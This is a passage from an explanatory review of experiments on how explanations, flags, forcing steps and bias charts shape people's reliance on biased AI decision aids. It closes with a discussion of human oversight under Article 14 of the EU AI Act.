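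The extra overrides did not make decisions more accurate, and the accuracy differences in the table are not significant. Highlighting the word "wife" shows how the aid reached its answer, but not whether the answer is wrong. The aid classified six women as teachers, and three of them were. A participant who became suspicious and overrode two of these recommendations at random would, on average, correct one mistake and make another.

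In this experiment, such overrides did not reduce accuracy because the aid's predictions were wrong for half of those women. If its predictions had been right for 80% of them, five random overrides would, on average, have corrected one mistake and introduced four.

Gendered highlights made error rates for women and men more equal. Without highlights, participants mistook 41% of women professors and 22% of men professors for teachers, a gap of 19 percentage points. With gendered highlights, the gap was about 10 points because participants made fewer of these mistakes about women and more about men. Job-related highlights widened the gap. Gendered highlights could count as a success if the main goal is equal error rates, but they did not help participants tell good advice from bad.

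### When explanations strengthen the bias

An explanation can also make a biased recommendation more convincing. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) had online workers play travel agents who bid for a night in real Airbnb listings in New York. To earn the most, participants had to bid the lowest price the host would accept. The analysis covers 459 people.

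For the first ten listings, most participants saw a price predicted by a real model that was either strongly biased against Black hosts or nearly unbiased. Some also saw colours that showed how each feature, including the host's race, had raised or lowered the prediction. Everyone bid on the last ten listings without help.

With the nearly unbiased model, the median participant bid less for Black hosts than for white hosts by 0.4% of the client's budget. With the strongly biased model, the gap was 8.2%, or about $16 on a $200 budget. Explanations widened the gap from 1.1% to 2.3% across the two models. For a pair of listings that were nearly identical except for the host's race, the median gap was zero without explanations and 3.6% with them.

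Wang, Liang and Yin suggest that the colours made the bias look like a pattern the model had discovered in the market. The bias did partly reflect market prices. Among comparable listings, Black hosts charged $135 on average and white hosts $162, so a lower bid for a Black host could be more accurate. The experiment therefore shows that explanations increased the influence of a racial pattern, but not that they led people to accept worse predictions.

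When the travel agents bid alone again, neither the model's bias nor the explanations had a detectable effect. But in the experiments with tissue samples, people kept making the AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. They had worked with that AI on 40 or 60 cases, while the travel agents had seen only ten predictions and no results.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people can notice a bias while following it more closely. The 350 participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with predictions from a real model trained on partly synthetic data. The model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. One version of the model used gender directly, and another used the applicant's university, which revealed gender when it was a women's college.

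Explanations helped people recognise that the model was unfair when it used gender, but not when it used the university. In both cases, people who saw explanations approved fewer women. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Explanations also raised the measured accuracy of the decisions, but this is weak evidence in favour of explanations, because the researchers had assigned genders to the loan records so that women repaid late more often. Decisions that followed the model's bias were therefore counted as accurate.

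Participants then learned that the model approved women too rarely to meet a common legal standard, and some also learned which universities were women's colleges. This information raised approvals of women among participants who had explanations and the version based on universities. But people who received both the explanations and the information did not decide significantly more fairly than people who received neither, so the information seems mostly to have undone the harm from the explanations.

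These results appear to conflict with those of Schoeffer and colleagues, whose participants overrode more recommendations when they saw gendered words. The difference may be due to the content of the explanations. Those based on gendered words gave no legitimate reason for calling someone a teacher, whereas those for the loan model listed gender alongside loan size and the applicant's job, so participants could disapprove of one reason and accept the others.

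### A chart of the aid's bias

An interface can also show users how biased the AI is. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole in invented cases based on real criminal records. Participants made decisions alone, with simulated AI recommendations, and with the same kind of recommendations plus a chart showing how biased the AI was and against which ethnic group.

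Daish and colleagues report that the charts made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when participants decided alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with charts.

Chance could produce almost the same figures. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and a gap calculated from fewer decisions is usually larger. Participants were right 60% of the time. Someone with that accuracy and no racial bias would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16, and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues state that a simulation beforehand had ruled out a significant effect of this kind, but the simple calculation suggests that little of the difference was due to the charts.

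Agreement with the AI barely changed, at 59% without charts and 57% with them. Participants also found the version with charts harder to use, rating it 65 out of 100 versus 73 for recommendations alone. The researchers had generated the charts at random, so no participant could have used them to find the wrong recommendations.

### Instructions and flags

Rewording an aid's advice may work better than explaining the advice. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, ran an online experiment in 2021 with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They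 randomly varied whether the summary described him as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

Some participants had no aid. The others received advice from GPT-2, a language model that the researchers had trained either to treat the groups alike or to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction, such as to call for police help, or a flag that the call carried a risk of violence. When the model detected no such risk, the instruction version recommended medical help and the flag version showed nothing.

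Without an aid, participants showed no detectable bias. With instructions from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men, and for Muslim men as for men whose religion was not mentioned. Non-experts showed similar gaps. With flags from the same model, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant gap.

A good remedy should do more than that. The next table shows how much a suggestion of violence or police help multiplied the odds that a participant called the police. Asterisks mark significant effects.

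| | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, unbiased model | 2.74* | 2.87* |
| Instruction, biased model | 2.82* | 3.82* |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57* | 1.18 |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Non-experts did not significantly follow either model's flags, so flags protected them from biased advice largely by making all the advice ineffective. Clinicians came closer to the ideal because they followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent and ignored the biased model's.

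Even so, the clinicians may not have recognised the bias. The biased model flagged violence more often overall, and Adam and colleagues think clinicians may have found that excessive. The evidence that clinicians treated the two models' flags differently is also borderline. "Unbiased" here means only that the model treated the groups alike. The experiment did not assess whether its advice was right in each case, so it cannot show how much good advice clinicians lost because of the flags.

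A flag may weaken an aid's influence compared with a recommendation because the user must still decide what to do about it. A recruiter can follow "Reject this applicant" without further thought, but one who reads "no recent experience" must decide whether that matters for the job.

### How recommendations change the evidence people require

Overall accuracy can hide an aid's effect on its users. Suppose two recruiters each judge 100 applicants, half of them suitable, and each makes 20 mistakes. The first rejects 16 suitable applicants and accepts 4 unsuitable ones, while the second makes 10 mistakes of each kind. They are equally accurate, but the second requires less evidence before accepting an applicant.

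In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for such a shift among 290 British adults. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no aid. Others saw yes-or-no recommendations prepared with GPT-4, which were right 70% of the time. These recommendations came alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group had tools for examining the evidence but no recommendation, an approach the researchers call hypothesis-driven support.

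Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But all three groups with recommendations needed less evidence than the unaided group to accept a theme, and the drop was largest with explanations. The group with hypothesis-driven support needed about as much evidence as the unaided group.

The shift that Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias" was not unfair treatment of a group, nor was it necessarily harmful. Unaided participants were very cautious, with a threshold of 1.16 on a scale where zero favours neither answer. Explanations lowered the threshold by 0.34, but people remained cautious. Even that shift could do harm in a task where false accusations are worse than missed ones. If an aid recommended accepting mostly younger applicants, the same process might lower the standard of evidence for them alone, but this experiment did not test that.

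The paper also concludes that experts were as susceptible as novices. Its experts were lay participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle. They were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not predict how much evidence they required. This does not show that recommendations shifted both groups' standards equally. Adam and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence that professional experience offers limited protection, because biased instructions influenced clinicians too.

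Participants took longer with the hypothesis-driven version, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

### Deciding first and other forcing steps

Designers can keep the recommendation but add steps that make people think before they accept it, an approach called cognitive forcing. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these steps come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a pause to consider another diagnosis.

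In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), one made people decide before they saw the recommendation, one slowed them down, and one let them choose whether and when to see it. The forcing designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

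The drop in overreliance does not measure how much correct advice people still followed. Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. That task resembles hiring with a biased aid more than most tasks do, because users cannot look up the right answer.

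A recruiter who decides before seeing the aid's answer makes an initial judgement without the aid's influence, and the employer gets a record of that judgement. When the recruiter's answer and the aid's differ, the recruiter must still choose between them.

In the first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer. The explanation made them more confident but did not improve their accuracy.

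When the AI disagreed with them, students who had felt least sure of their own answer adopted the AI's 82% of the time, and those who had felt surest did so 36% of the time. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can therefore protect a user's bias as well as their well-founded judgements. For example, a recruiter who is confidently wrong about older applicants may keep rejecting them, even with a fair aid.

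Practising without the aid first did not protect people in the tissue-sample experiments. Miller (2023) also objects in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that existing forcing designs still explain only the answer the machine recommends. Benk and Miller tested hypothesis-driven support, which is meant to help people weigh several answers instead.

### Matching the support to the task

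Explanations sometimes help people both follow an AI's correct advice and reject its wrong advice. In another study by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students answered ten logic questions from an American law school admission test. The AI was right on six and wrong on four. Each student saw the AI's answers alone or with one of three kinds of support.

| Support | Followed correct advice | Gave the right answer despite wrong advice | Accuracy |
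|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With an explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's own explanations had the best results on every measure, and only the students who saw them beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. Even those students corrected no more than half of its errors. The paper reports identical test statistics for the differences in accuracy and in error correction, so one set may be a copying mistake, but the advantage in accuracy is large.

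The same kind of explanation did not help with visual puzzles. Among 100 other students, those who saw written explanations followed 84% of the correct advice but recovered from 16% of the wrong advice. Those who saw probabilities followed 76% of the correct advice and recovered from 37.5% of the wrong advice. Neither difference was significant, and each group had only 20 people.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a logic question because both are in words. The studies also used different AI models, so the task may not fully explain their different results. *AI Watchdog* cites five earlier studies with 731 people for a related account, that explanations reduce overreliance only when checking the answer takes less effort than solving the problem alone. With a written argument, a student can check each step against the question.

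Explanations that show similar past cases give mixed results. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), these explanations helped people use correct advice without making them worse at handling wrong advice, while highlighted features increased reliance whether or not the AI was right. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more correct advice when they saw similar cases than when they saw highlighted features, but they rejected wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

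None of these studies of matching used an aid that was biased against a group, and such bias is harder to check for. A recruiter can read one applicant's file and the explanation for the score without finding anything wrong, because the ten-point penalty shows up only in a comparison of many applicants. A useful explanation would have to make that comparison, for example by showing how older and younger applicants with similar experience scored.

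### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

European law relies on people to catch faults in AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

The system must enable its overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, a term the Act extends to over-reliance in general. The Act applies these requirements "as appropriate and proportionate".

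Under the 2024 text, this duty would start applying to uses such as hiring on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest. Whether the duty already binds a provider depends on the outcome of that proposal.

There is little evidence that people who know about automation bias can resist it, as the part about automation bias assumes. Vicente and Matute found that a warning about AI errors helped only partly, even in a task that was easy to check. Goyal and colleagues' participants recognised that the loan model was unfair but still approved fewer women. Schoeffer and colleagues' participants overrode more recommendations but were no better at choosing which to override. In the German hiring experiment, only 41% of those who used the biased aid reported its bias, even when asked directly.

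These experiments are an indirect test, because they made people aware of faults in the aid, while Article 14 calls for users to be aware of their own automation bias. A recruiter could know about automation bias and still be unable to tell which scores are ten points too low.

The Act asks for suitable interface tools as well as awareness. Adam and colleagues' results give some support to that approach, because flags reduced a biased model's influence even though nobody told participants it was biased. But Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate oversight. A provider could add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual but keep an interface that tells recruiters whom to reject.
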